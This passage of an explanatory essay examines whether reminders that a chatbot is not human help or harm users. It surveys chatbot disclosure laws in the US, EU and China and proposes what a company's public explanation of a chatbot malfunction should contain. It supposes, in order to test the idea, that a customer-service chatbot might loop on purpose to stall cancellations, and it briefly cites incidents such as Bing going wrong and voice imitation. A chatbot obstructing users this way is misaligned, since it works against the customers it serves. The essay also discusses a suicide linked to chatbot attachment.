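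Some researchers think reminding people that a chatbot isn't human could do harm. In a February 2026 opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to bring people closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment. It could also make a lonely person feel lonelier by pointing out that their only source of support isn't a person. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, someone might think about suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. They mention a young person who expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

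Other research supports the claim that users already know they are talking to an AI. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* uses the term "dual consciousness" for knowing that a chatbot can't care while still feeling connected to it. One Replika user wrote that their chatbot "does genuinely make me happy", even though they knew "in the back of my head" that it was an AI. Reminding such users that the chatbot is an AI doesn't correct a false belief, because they don't have one.

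But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe a risk without measuring how often it occurs. Some users do lose track of what they are talking to, as Micky Small seems to have done when she went to the beach to meet Aven, and an earlier reminder might have helped her. A notice when someone first opens an app is also very different from one that interrupts a conversation about suicide. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts and want research on when to send or pause them.

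Banks and Li suggest that leaving users undecided about whether a chatbot has a mind might be better than repeatedly telling them it doesn't. Their experiment only weakly supports this, because it measured first impressions of how companionable Jackie seemed, not whether anyone benefited or was harmed, and only two participants regularly used an AI companion. A company that leaves the question open may also profit from the uncertainty.

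Explaining how chatbots work may do more than repeating what chatbots aren't. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) cites a finding by Mara and colleagues that people who know more about AI anthropomorphize a language model less. This is a correlation, and five minutes of teaching may not be enough, judging by the machine video in Chen and colleagues' study. A notice shown when the chatbot fails could work better because it explains something the user has just seen, but that needs testing.

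### What the law requires

By late 2026, laws in California, New York, the European Union and China required companies to disclose that certain chatbots are not human. The table lists the main duties and shows the two state laws as originally passed.

| Law | Required notice | Does it cover customer-service chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | That a companion chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human; for known minors, also a reminder at least every three hours | No |
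| New York's companion law | That the user isn't communicating with a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation | No |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | That the user is interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | Yes |
| China's interim measures on humanlike AI services | That the user is interacting with an AI; a reminder about time spent after every two hours of continuous use | No |

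None of these provisions requires a company to explain a malfunction to the user. Only the European one would normally apply to the phone company's chatbot, and the company could comply by identifying the chatbot as an AI when the conversation starts. The AI Act has separate rules on reporting serious incidents to the authorities and on explaining certain decisions about individuals, but both concern high-risk systems and wouldn't usually cover a loop on a customer-service page.

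China's measures, in force since 15 July 2026, come closest. They cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures expressly exclude customer service and work assistants. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 10 requires providers to find and correct system errors promptly and to keep logs. Article 21 requires them to set deadlines for handling complaints and to tell users the outcome. A user who complained that a companion had begun to speak in their place would be entitled to a reply, but the provider might only have to say that it had fixed the problem.

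The measures also require providers to give advance notice, where possible, before ending a service. They don't require notice when a provider replaces the model behind a companion, although the provider must give the authorities a safety assessment if new technology results in a major change. In the translated text, the two-hour reminder applies to everyone, although Latham & Watkins' summary links it to users who show signs of dependence. Unlike New York's three-hour notice, the reminder is about time spent and needn't mention that the companion isn't human, so it may avoid some of the distress that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear.

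These rules don't cover malfunctions, largely because lawmakers were focused on other harms. Xin's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) compares a draft of China's measures with the two American state laws. According to Xin, the American approach leaves relationships with AI to individual choice and intervenes only to prevent extreme harm such as suicide, while China tries to build social values into the design of the services. Neither approach treats an unexplained failure as a harm in itself.

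### What a public explanation should contain

Where no law requires an explanation, companies decide how much to disclose, and their statements vary widely. Google identified a looping bug in Gemini but did not say what had triggered it. Microsoft described the conditions in which Bing went wrong, then shortened Bing's chat sessions. OpenAI reported how well its voice classifier worked but did not explain step by step what had caused the voice imitation. In its assessment of the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic tested competing explanations and withdrew one it had given earlier.

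A statement can also address a suspected motive directly. In September 2025, after users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, Anthropic published a technical account in which it attributed the problem to three bugs. One of them could make Thai or Chinese characters appear in answers to English questions. Anthropic also stated that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load. Customers couldn't check this claim, but the detailed account of the bugs gave them another explanation to weigh against the suspected motive.

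For the forty lines, a useful statement from the phone company might read as follows, with invented figures:

> On 3 March, our chatbot got stuck repeating a line in 212 of 9,400 conversations. This happened in 43 of the 1,900 conversations about cancelling and 169 of the 7,500 about other subjects. We removed the repeated lines from 50 of the affected conversations and ran them again, and the chatbot answered the question in 48. Its instructions, which we have published, do not tell it to delay cancellations. We don't yet know why the fault began that day. The chatbot now stops after four identical lines. If you tried to cancel on 3 March, we will end your contract from that date.

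The rate is about 2.3% for both kinds of conversation, which is hard to reconcile with a chatbot that loops to keep customers. A higher rate for cancellations wouldn't have proved that motive, because those requests might lead to the stock phrase more often. The rerun supports repeated text as the immediate cause, and the admission about 3 March shows what remains unexplained. By backdating the cancellations, the company also gives up any money it would have made from the fault, which removes one reason to suspect a motive.

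But this is the company's own account. Blaming a bug is convenient for a company, especially if it did want customers to give up. Outsiders would need the logs and the complete instructions to check the figures, and the disclosure rules in the table don't give customers a right to see either.
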